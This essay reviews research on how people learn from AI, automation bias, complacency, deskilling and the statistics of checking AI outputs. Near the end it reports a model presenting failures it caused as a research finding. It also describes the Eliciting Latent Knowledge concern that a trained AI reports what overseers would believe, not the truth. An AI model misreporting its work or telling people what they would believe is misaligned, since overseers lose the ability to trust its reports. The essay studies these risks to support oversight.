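Experiments on four-dimensional space test whether interactive displays can build an intuition for something outside all ordinary experience. Nobody has seen a four-dimensional object, but the geometry is simple. The distance between two points adds one term to the familiar formula:

$$d = \sqrt{\Delta x^2 + \Delta y^2 + \Delta z^2 + \Delta w^2}$$

Two points that are 3 units apart in ordinary space and 4 units apart along the fourth dimension are therefore 5 units apart. Someone who ignored the fourth dimension would answer 3.

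A computer can show a four-dimensional object in slices. Just as a ball passing through a sheet of paper appears on the paper as a circle that grows and then shrinks, a four-dimensional object passing through ordinary space appears as a solid that changes shape. *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces* (Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh, 2020) reviews an experiment in which four adults watched objects like this in virtual reality and judged distances and angles without feedback. The true values accounted for between 29% and 81% of the variation in their answers, depending on the person and the task. The experimenters considered the participants' mental images primitive and short-lived.

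In an earlier experiment, *Four-dimensional spatial reasoning in humans* (2008), people practised in a four-dimensional maze and learned to point back accurately to where they had started. Ogmen and colleagues report that the five participants practised at home for several weeks and received feedback on every trial. In the laboratory, they improved quickly over about 20 trials, levelled off, and improved again after about 160, which a short experiment would have missed.

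Active control may matter less than advocates of interactive tools expect. In *A case study on human learning of four dimensional objects* (2009), one experienced observer learned to judge distances just by watching the objects move. In *Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces*, however, hard tasks became as easy as the simpler ones when people could move their heads to change their viewpoint. These participants were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so their confidence gave some indication of their accuracy.

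The main dispute is whether people learned four-dimensional geometry or found a shortcut. One critic pointed out that people could solve the maze with three-dimensional information alone, and that distance is one-dimensional even when the object has more dimensions. She therefore asked three adults to judge four-dimensional volume, and their answers still followed the true values. Ogmen and colleagues add that feedback, which speeds up learning, can also help people find cues that give the right answer for the wrong reason. AI users could also come to rely on such cues, and their apparent understanding would fail when those cues were missing.

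### What showed that people were right

In each of these cases, something other than the learner's growing confidence showed whether the new judgement was correct.

| What people learned | What graded their judgement | Why that standard deserves trust |
|---|---|---|
| New ideas in chess | AlphaZero's choice of move | Such programs beat the best people |
| Better moves in Go | KataGo's estimate of the chance of winning | Such programs beat the best people |
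| A relationship between properties of knots | A proof | Other mathematicians can check each step |
| Distances in four dimensions | A formula | It follows from the definition of distance |

The standard is less direct in the two games, because a machine did the grading. In chess, the machine that taught the players also graded them. This is reasonable when the machine's strength is beyond doubt. In Go, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185, while no person has passed 3,900. On the usual formula for such ratings, a player rated 3,900 would beat it in about one game in 1,600.

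Few other AI systems have a record like that. Suppose an AI teaches doctors a new sign of disease on scans and also grades their final test. Their scores will improve whether they have learned its insight or its mistakes. A hospital would have to grade the doctors' answers against biopsy results or what later happened to the patients.

Learning from a machine also makes a person less useful as an independent check on it. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and an AI is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right about 95% of the time. If the doctor learns to reproduce all of the AI's answers, the doctor's accuracy rises to 90%, but their agreement no longer adds any evidence because the doctor now repeats the AI's errors instead of catching them.

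None of these studies directly tested whether people could catch a machine's errors. The grandmasters had to find AlphaZero's moves, and even after studying they missed more than half. They might do better at recognising a good move than at finding one, since several admired AlphaZero's plans once they saw them. But they knew the plans were AlphaZero's, which may have influenced their opinion. A better test would mix AlphaZero's real choices with plausible inferior moves, present all of them as AlphaZero's, and ask the players which to reject. Comparing the results before and after the lessons would show whether learning the concepts had made the players better at telling good moves from inferior ones.

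### Concepts that may not fit human minds

Some of a machine's concepts may be too complicated or too strange for anyone to learn, as Olah expected of systems that surpass people. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this in a network that plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts, such as control of the centre, could be detected in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. This shows that the deeper layers don't represent familiar concepts in an easily readable form, but people might still be able to learn the concepts that are there.

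Only a small share of AlphaZero's concepts passed Schut and colleagues' filters, but this is weak evidence for or against people's ability to learn the machine's concepts. The first filter used an AI student, so its results are little guide to what a person could learn. The grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed, so we can infer little from their success about the rest. The method could also find only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network's activity, and others may take a more complicated form.

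There is better evidence that machines and people can arrive at the same ideas independently. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in the program, which had never seen a human game or been rewarded for human-like play. The game itself probably makes some ideas useful to any strong player. The same may be true in medicine or physics, where people and machines study the same world, but the ideas they share might not include the ones that give a machine its advantage.

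Teaching by example also reduces the problem, because people can use a concept even if existing words don't fit it. The grandmasters got better at using ideas that the researchers struggled to describe, and people made sensible judgements about four-dimensional objects they could barely picture.

How well people can learn a machine's concepts also depends on the learner. In another four-dimensional experiment that Ogmen and colleagues review, 12 people had up to three hours to explore a virtual object before a navigation test. Eight did well, three did badly and one dropped out. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because they suspected that only people at the frontier of human knowledge could learn concepts just beyond it, and they expect other players might need different teaching methods. The knot project likewise relied on specialists who could recognise a meaningful quantity in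 three unexplained numbers.

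## How long use changes vigilance and skill

Long use of an AI could make people worse at catching its errors, even as they come to feel that they know it well. Most people use an AI to avoid work, and the longer it performs well, the less reason they have to check it. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves, by contrast, were working hard to understand it.

### How a good record weakens checking

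As an AI's errors become rarer, checking catches an error less often, so a sensible user checks less and turns to other work. But a user who checks less also learns less about the AI. Suppose an AI gives 500 answers and 2% of them are wrong. A user who checks them all can find ten errors. A user who checks one answer in ten will find one error on average, and has a 36% chance of finding none. If this user finds one error and counts every unchecked answer as right, they will conclude that the AI is wrong about 0.2% of the time, which gives them a reason to check even less.

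A better system may therefore improve safety less than its accuracy suggests. If *e* is the share of answers that are wrong and *d* is the share of errors that the user catches, the share of answers that are wrong and go unnoticed is

$$\text{missed} = e\,(1-d)$$

Suppose an AI gets 10% of its answers wrong and its user catches 80% of the errors. The user then misses 2 wrong answers in every 100. If the AI improves until only 3% of its answers are wrong, but the user relaxes and catches only 40% of the errors, the user misses 1.8 in every 100. The AI makes 70% fewer errors, but the number the user misses falls by only 10%.

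Checking also takes skill, which people keep by practising. An accountant who prepares tax returns every day knows what a plausible figure looks like, but may be less sure after five years of approving an AI's drafts.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers of industrial plants automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave those operators to watch the automation and take over when it fails. She cited research suggesting that after about half an hour, even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. Conditions are usually abnormal when the automation fails, so the operator needs more skill than usual after a long time without practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human help, may require the greatest investment in training.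 The first operators of automated plants had learned by running the process by hand, but their successors would not have that experience.

Bainbridge also described a problem that training can't solve. If a computer makes decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, the person watching has no sound way to tell whether a decision is right and can judge only whether it seems acceptable. She called monitoring of this kind "an impossible task".

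### Following a computer against the instruments

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a classic experiment on automation bias. Skitka appears to describe the same experiment in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students operated a simple flight simulator, using a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They also had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. There were 100 such events over eight trials of about eight minutes each.

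Half of the students had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Six times it failed to announce an event, and another six times it recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted. The researchers told the students that the aid could fail but that the other instruments were always right. The table combines figures from Skitka and from Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), an article about the experiment.

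| Measure | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed when the aid gave no prompt | 41% | 3% |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 65% | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Psychologists call missing an event an omission error and acting on a wrong recommendation a commission error. Students without the aid almost always responded to the same six events that the aid did not announce, so the events were easy to notice. Students with the aid still did better overall because it was right so often. Removing it would have prevented the errors it introduced but caused more of the ordinary ones.

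The students underestimated the aid's reliability. It announced 94% of events, but their average estimate was 81%. They still followed most of its wrong recommendations. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots showed a similar gap between what they believed and what they did. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which a warning system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other fire indicators they could check. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, but in a questionnaire afterwards they said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

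Skitka's students had used their aid for little more than an hour, so vigilance can fall quickly. Steady performance by the automation seems to contribute to the drop. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people carried out flight tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people caught about 33% of its failures. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they caught about 82%.

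*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) examined more reliable systems and more experienced users. In two studies, people carried out a flight task by hand while monitoring automated systems. An earlier thesis, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), concluded that complex tasks and extensive experience may severely impair people's ability to notice unexpected states in a highly reliable system. This suggests that experience with such a system does not give people a feel for when it is about to fail. Rare failures offer few chances to learn what one looks like, and every uneventful hour makes looking for one seem less worthwhile.

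Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. They consider attention central to both. Complacency appears mainly when people have several things to do at once, and simple practice does not overcome it. This matters for AI because people rarely watch a chatbot work and instead use the time it saves to do something else.

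### Doctors who receive wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether experience protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. They showed 27 radiologists a series of mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were all correct at first, but later some were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so experience helped considerably, but even they misrated most of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

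The study is now mainly of historical interest as a guide to AI, since the suggestions didn't come from a working system. In a randomised trial, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave recommendations from a language model, ChatGPT-4o, to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. One group saw correct recommendations for six written cases, while the other saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored about 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and the second about 73%.

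The trial shows that training does not make doctors immune to a model's errors, but it compared wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. It also presented errors far more often than a good current model would probably make them. That could have made doctors more suspicious than they would be at work, or made the harm look larger by giving them more errors to follow. Neither study followed doctors over time, so neither shows whether long use made them more likely to accept wrong advice.

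### Doctors who work without AI after getting used to it

To find out whether using AI makes doctors less skilled, researchers have to observe them working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) did so at four centres in Poland for *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. After that, the examination date determined whether the AI was on, so doctors still did some examinations without it.

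The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged about 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

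If the AI caused this, it did so very quickly, and lost practice is probably not the main reason. The doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without the AI, and the number of unaided examinations fell by only 18%. They may instead have searched the screen less carefully because they had become used to help. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, and cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. Such a lapse might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

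There are also good reasons to doubt that the AI caused the drop. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look most closely. The biggest drops came at the two centres that had found the most adenomas beforehand, as would happen if their earlier results had been unusually high by chance.

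With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, more than they found without it in the same period but fewer than before it arrived. This could mean that the AI made up for about half of a loss it had caused, or that the second group of patients had fewer adenomas. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, and the number of cancers barely changed.

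Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would switch between periods with and without AI in a random order. They also point out that earlier trials, which typically compared colonoscopies with and without AI at the same hospitals, exaggerate the benefit of AI if doctors search less carefully on days without it. At the Polish centres, AI seemed to raise detection by about three percentage points, but detection had been even higher before doctors started using it.

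### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people give a tool part of the work but keep thinking about the problem, as when an engineer uses a calculator. They see it as broader than automation bias because the person stops reasoning altogether instead of making a particular kind of error.

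Their experiments used seven questions that tempt people towards a wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation.

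In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without a chatbot answered 45.8% of questions correctly. Those with one answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

That last figure makes the chatbot look more harmful than it was. Most people without a chatbot also got the questions wrong, presumably often because they fell for the same tempting answer. Many who followed a wrong answer would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. If the harm came only from the 53% of questions on which people consulted the chatbot, accuracy on those questions fell by about 27 percentage points.

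Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. In a later experiment that measured confidence after each question, people felt about as sure of their answers when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right, so judging the AI by how sure they felt would have taught them very little about its accuracy.

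Shaw and Nave show that people often adopt a chatbot's wrong answers, and infer that these people stopped thinking. But someone who worked on a problem, got stuck and then accepted the chatbot's answer would look the same in the results. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, which suggests that ability matters as well as willingness to think. The participants answered only seven questions in one session, so the experiments do not show whether months of use make people more likely to defer to a chatbot.

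### Studies that follow users over time

In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) followed 71 computer science students as they learned to use GitHub Copilot, an AI that writes and explains code. The students completed surveys before and after a lecture in which they tried Copilot, and again after a project of about ten days. The project was to add a feature to a program with about 23,500 lines of code.

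| Change in trust that students reported | After the lecture | After the project |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 49.3% | 39.4% |
| Stayed the same | 33.8% | 23.9% |
| Decreased | 16.9% | 36.6% |

More students lost trust in Copilot after extended use than after first use. Over half of those whose trust fell during the project mentioned incorrect code, and the same share said that Copilot needed a competent programmer. After Copilot repeatedly failed to identify the right file, one student had to find it themselves.

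Yet average agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose slightly at each stage, from 2.96 to 3.08 and then 3.15 on a five-point scale, although these changes were not statistically significant. This is consistent with the students' reports of how their trust changed, since slightly more reported an increase than a decrease even after the project. An average can also hide opposite changes among individual students.

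The study measured attitudes, so it can't show whether anyone's trust became better calibrated. A student who lost trust after seeing bad code may have reached a more accurate view of Copilot or may have overreacted to a few failures. Telling these apart would require knowing how often Copilot was right for each student and which of its suggestions the student accepted. Programming is also a favourable setting for learning when to trust an AI, because code that doesn't work often fails visibly. In other subjects, students might have noticed fewer errors and had less reason to lose trust.

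Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) tested people's answers in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*. They surveyed students and academic staff at a German university campus three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. The participants changed somewhat between surveys. The share who used AI every day rose from 52.4% in the first survey to 95.7% in the last.

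Participants tried four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to finding the best solution under several constraints. Accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest problem to 47.8% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, participants' confidence that their solution was correct exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 points. They were also less confident that they could prove a solution correct than they were in the solution itself.

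The researchers see this as evidence that the hard part of working with AI is shifting from producing solutions to verifying them. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the fall in accuracy was between easy and hard problems, not between the start and end of the six months, so it doesn't show that anyone lost skill. The study had no group without AI, and people are often overconfident about hard problems even without it. The survey asked only participants who had used ChatGPT on a problem whether they thought the solution was correct, so the 34.6-point gap may partly come from comparing different people. With 23 participants, one person's answer changes a result by more than four points.

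Neither study measured whether people got better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. To measure this, researchers would need to show the same people outputs already known to be right or wrong, once when they start using a system and again after months of use, and compare which ones they accept each time. A group that used no AI would take the same tests, since people may improve or get worse for other reasons.

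### Reminders, training and a second person

The obvious remedy for automation bias is to tell people to check the aid's recommendations. Skitka tested this in another experiment with the same simulator, in which 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. Some were told that they could verify the recommendations, and others that they must. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" with every recommendation.

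None of this made a detectable difference, and neither did having a second person. Putting two people in charge can fail because each leaves the checking to the other. Teaching students about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them did help. Those students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong recommendations (43%), compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but the lesson had no effect on how many events they missed.

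This result qualifies Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Training can reduce at least one kind of error, but the students used the simulator soon after the lesson, before months of good results could make the warning seem unnecessary.

### Planted errors

An organisation can also put known errors among a system's outputs and see whether people catch them. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and telling screeners straight away whether they spotted them. This gives screeners a reason to keep looking even when real threats are extremely rare.

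Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which ten are wrong, and the organisation adds 40 outputs with planted errors. Errors now make up almost 5% of what people see instead of 1%, so checks find something more often. The organisation can also measure vigilance. If people catch 30 of the 40 planted errors, the best estimate is that they catch 75% of errors like these, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 86%. Without planted errors, it would know how many real errors people had caught but not how many they had missed.

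In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated process with help from an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. Seeing the aid fail seems to have increased checking more than being told that it could fail.

Planted errors work only if they resemble real ones. If a hospital plants obvious mistakes in an AI's reports, the staff will learn to catch obvious mistakes, and they may score well while still missing subtler ones. The organisation must also remove every planted error before anyone acts on it. And if people know how many errors to expect, they may stop looking once they have found that many.

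### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People can't adopt an AI's answer without thinking if they have to commit to their own first. Committing first had some benefit in the apartment experiments. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the approach more directly in *To Trust or to Think*, in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the AI's answer and others had to ask for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them less.

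Deciding before seeing the AI's answer also keeps people in practice, and their answers form a record of what they can do without help. If a doctor's first answers get worse over a year, the hospital can see the decline even if the doctor doesn't notice it. But the doctor has to do the whole task every time, so the AI saves much less time than it was supposed to. A user might also enter a careless guess just to reach the AI's answer, which wouldn't preserve skill or vigilance.

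The method helps least when people ask an AI about things they don't understand, since their own answer may be little better than a guess. Even a capable person may dismiss a correct answer from the AI because they have already committed to another one.

### Rewards and feedback

Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether rewards and feedback would make people scrutinise the chatbot more closely. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had been correct. The other group got no rewards or feedback. Everyone also answered one question without the chatbot.

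| Measure | No rewards or feedback | Rewards and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's right answers followed | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Chatbot's wrong answers followed | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Accuracy without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

With rewards and feedback, people rejected more than twice as many of the chatbot's wrong answers and accepted slightly more of its right ones. So they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious, but they still followed most of the wrong answers.

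Much of the improvement may have come from people working harder, since accuracy also rose by about 22 points on questions they answered without the chatbot. Compared with having no chatbot, getting wrong answers from it still lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the group without rewards and feedback and by about 19 in the group with them. These figures are rough because each person answered only one question without the chatbot, but they show no reduction in the harm from wrong answers.

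The experiment can't separate the effect of money from the effect of feedback, because the same people received both. The two might have different effects over a longer period. Money gives people a reason to check, while feedback also shows them how often the system is wrong. The chatbot in this experiment was wrong about half the time, so even a few questions could reveal that it was unreliable. With an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, 99 out of 100 pieces of feedback would encourage a user to relax.

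## From answers that can be checked to answers that cannot

Suppose a user avoids complacency, keeps in practice, and after a year knows how often an AI is right on questions they can check. To trust it on questions they can't check, they must still infer that it is right on those too because it was right on the others. The hope that experience could teach people when to trust uncheckable answers depends on this inference.

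Shen calls this kind of step inference, as opposed to estimation, in which people score a system on a sample of the cases they care about. Inference can easily go wrong. For example, developers of early medical models tested them on one hospital's patients and wrongly concluded that the models would work at another hospital.

The other hospital could at least have tested the model on its own patients. Someone with uncheckable questions doesn't have that option.

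### How much a clean record proves

Even estimation takes more evidence than people might expect. Suppose someone checks *n* answers and finds no errors. If the system's true error rate is *e* and its errors are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-e)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

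The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The table shows how many clean checks different claims need, and how long those checks would take at ten minutes each.

| Claim about the error rate | Clean checks needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | About 30 | 5 hours |
| Below 1% | About 300 | 50 hours |
| Below 0.1% | About 3,000 | 500 hours |
| Below 0.01% | About 30,000 | 5,000 hours, or nearly three working years |

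A single error raises the number needed for the 1% claim from about 300 to about 475. Even with an error rate of 0.01%, a service that answered a million medical questions a day would make 100 mistakes daily.

Engineers met this problem long before chatbots existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a common requirement for civil aircraft, fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude after a program has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

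$$P = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, a program therefore has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure. Before giving a program a 50% chance of running a billion hours without failure, this observer would have to watch it do so for that long already, or about 114,000 years. An observer who reached that level of confidence after a short test must have had most of it before the test.

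Testing also tends to expose the faults that often cause errors before those that rarely do. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A program can contain many such faults and still have an excellent record. Bell's telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

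A repair can also introduce a new fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini, running the repaired program for a long time seems to be the only way to be confident that it hasn't. An AI update can introduce new faults too, so 300 checks that found no errors in last month's model are weaker evidence about this month's.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that faster computers had made very long tests feasible. But longer tests make it more important to know whether the test oracle, which decides if an output is correct, can be trusted. If checkers catch only a fraction *d* of errors, the upper bound on the error rate after *n* clean checks becomes about 3/(*nd*). A checker who misses half the errors needs 600 clean checks for an upper bound of 1%. If checkers never notice a certain kind of error, *d* is zero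 for that kind, and no number of checks can rule it out.

### Are the unchecked questions of the same kind?

The 3/*n* rule applies only to questions like the ones people checked. Let *c* be the share of a user's questions that they can check, *e<sub>c</sub>* the error rate on those and *e<sub>u</sub>* the error rate on the rest. The overall error rate is

$$e = c\,e_c + (1-c)\,e_u$$

Suppose a user can check the answers to 70% of their questions and finds no errors in 300 of those answers chosen at random. The user can be fairly confident that *e<sub>c</sub>* is below 1%, but the checks put no limit on *e<sub>u</sub>*. If the system is wrong on 10% of the uncheckable questions, the overall error rate could be as high as 3.7%. If it is wrong on all of them, the overall rate could be almost 31%.

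*e<sub>u</sub>* may be higher because questions that are hard for people to check may also be hard for an AI to answer, and because developers can train a system most directly on tasks that a program can grade. But difficulty for people doesn't reliably predict difficulty for an AI, since some tasks that are very hard for people, such as multiplying long numbers, are easy for computers.

Engineers can often reason from a hard case to an easier one. A bridge that holds 20 tonnes, for example, will hold 10. Littlewood and Strigini warn that nobody can assume the same of software, which can fail on a particular combination of ordinary inputs. They also found no convincing way to measure how similar two software products or problems are. They ask, for instance, whether software that lands an aircraft automatically is similar to software that carries out the pilot's steering commands. A lawyer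 might likewise wonder how well an AI's record on employment contracts predicts its reliability on shipping contracts.

When checking is possible but expensive, an organisation can avoid this inference by checking a random sample. A company that gets 10,000 answers a year about its contracts could pay lawyers to examine 300 of them. If the lawyers find three errors, the best estimate of the error rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%. If they examined only the answers that were easiest to check, the company would again have to infer the accuracy of the harder answers from the easier ones. The method fails where no lawyer could tell whether an answer was right.

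### How people generalise from one answer to another

Most users judge what else a system can do from the few answers they have seen, not from a random sample. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of this. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and literature.

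For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed patterns that a small language model could learn to predict. A wrong answer to a chemistry question, for example, was likely to change their estimate for a question on metabolism. Wrong answers were more likely to change an estimate than right ones.

These patterns would make sense for judging a person, but they sometimes failed for language models. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly worked out an economic quantity and then got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It also correctly tracked the positions of players in a football match, then failed on an almost identical problem. People who saw the right answers became more confident that the model would get the other questions right.

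A more capable model can therefore serve its users worse if its limits are harder to see. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. Users of the weaker model may soon discover its limits and ask it only about arithmetic, while users of the stronger one may conclude that it can do all mathematics. If they ask it about all three subjects equally often, a third of its answers will be wrong.

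Vafa and colleagues then tested whether this happened with eight real models. They scored how well their predictions of people's beliefs matched each model's performance. Higher scores are better. Each column represents users who require a different level of confidence before they rely on a model.

| Model | 50% confidence | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
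| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored highest for users who required 50% confidence and lowest for those who required 99%. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. In the 99% column, the score depends almost entirely on the questions that a model got wrong. GPT-4's 0.379 means that people would have given it roughly a 62% chance of being right on those questions, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. That difference is tiny, and the score barely reflects that GPT-4 made fewer mistakes. A cautious user might still have received fewer wrong answers from GPT-4. More importantly, people would have expected each of the eight models to be right more often than not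 on the questions it got wrong.

All these models are now obsolete, and people saw only one earlier answer before revising each estimate. Vafa and colleagues expected people to generalise differently as they learned more about AI.

### Top scores and ordinary work

Recent models give people much more impressive evidence to generalise from. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether high benchmark scores carry over to its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's work. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on open-ended ones that called for judgement.

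In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their word limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't produce an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the finished report could have believed that finding.

A follow-up the next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that topped Epoch's index of benchmark results. Those two were roughly level on the index, so someone who knew only their benchmark results would have had no reason to expect Claude Fable 5.2 to score 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's tasks, as it did.

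These scores measure the quality of work, so 65% doesn't mean that a model's statements are true 65% of the time. The gap may also close quickly. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. But Epoch's staff could see the gap only because they knew what good work looked like and graded it by hand, so people would miss a similar gap on questions that no one can grade.

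### True answers and believable answers

So far, the worry has been that a system might be less capable on questions people can't check. It might also be able to answer them correctly but have learned to do something else. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this second problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center.

Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the vault's cameras will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a convincing picture of it in front of a camera. The AI's predictions may depend on an internal representation of what really happened, but a person watching the screen will believe that the diamond is safe.

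The owners want to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases in which they are sure of the answer, and reward it when its answer matches theirs. At least two strategies would earn full marks:

- **Report the truth:** work out what happened to the diamond and answer accordingly.
- **Report what a person would believe:** work out what someone watching the cameras would conclude, and give that answer.

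The strategies give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, and differ only where people would be fooled. Bayes' rule shows why more checking doesn't help. Let *T* be the hypothesis that the system reports the truth, *B* the hypothesis that it reports what people would believe, and *D* the results of all the checks:

$$\frac{P(T \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid T)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(B)}$$

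Both hypotheses predict the same results, so the first fraction on the right is 1. The 30,000 clean checks therefore shouldn't change how likely the owners think the truthful strategy is relative to the other.

Mistakes in the training answers make this problem worse. If people mark 20 of 1,000 answers wrongly, a truthful system scores 980, while one that reports what people believe scores 1,000. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training for human approval made small models' errors harder to catch. Such training could also push a system toward reporting what people believe.

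The report considers the worst case and doesn't show that real systems behave this way. Training might favour the truthful strategy, for instance because reporting a fact takes less work than simulating a person's opinion of it. Christiano and his co-authors examined several ways to encourage this, but for each one they could imagine a system that would defeat it.

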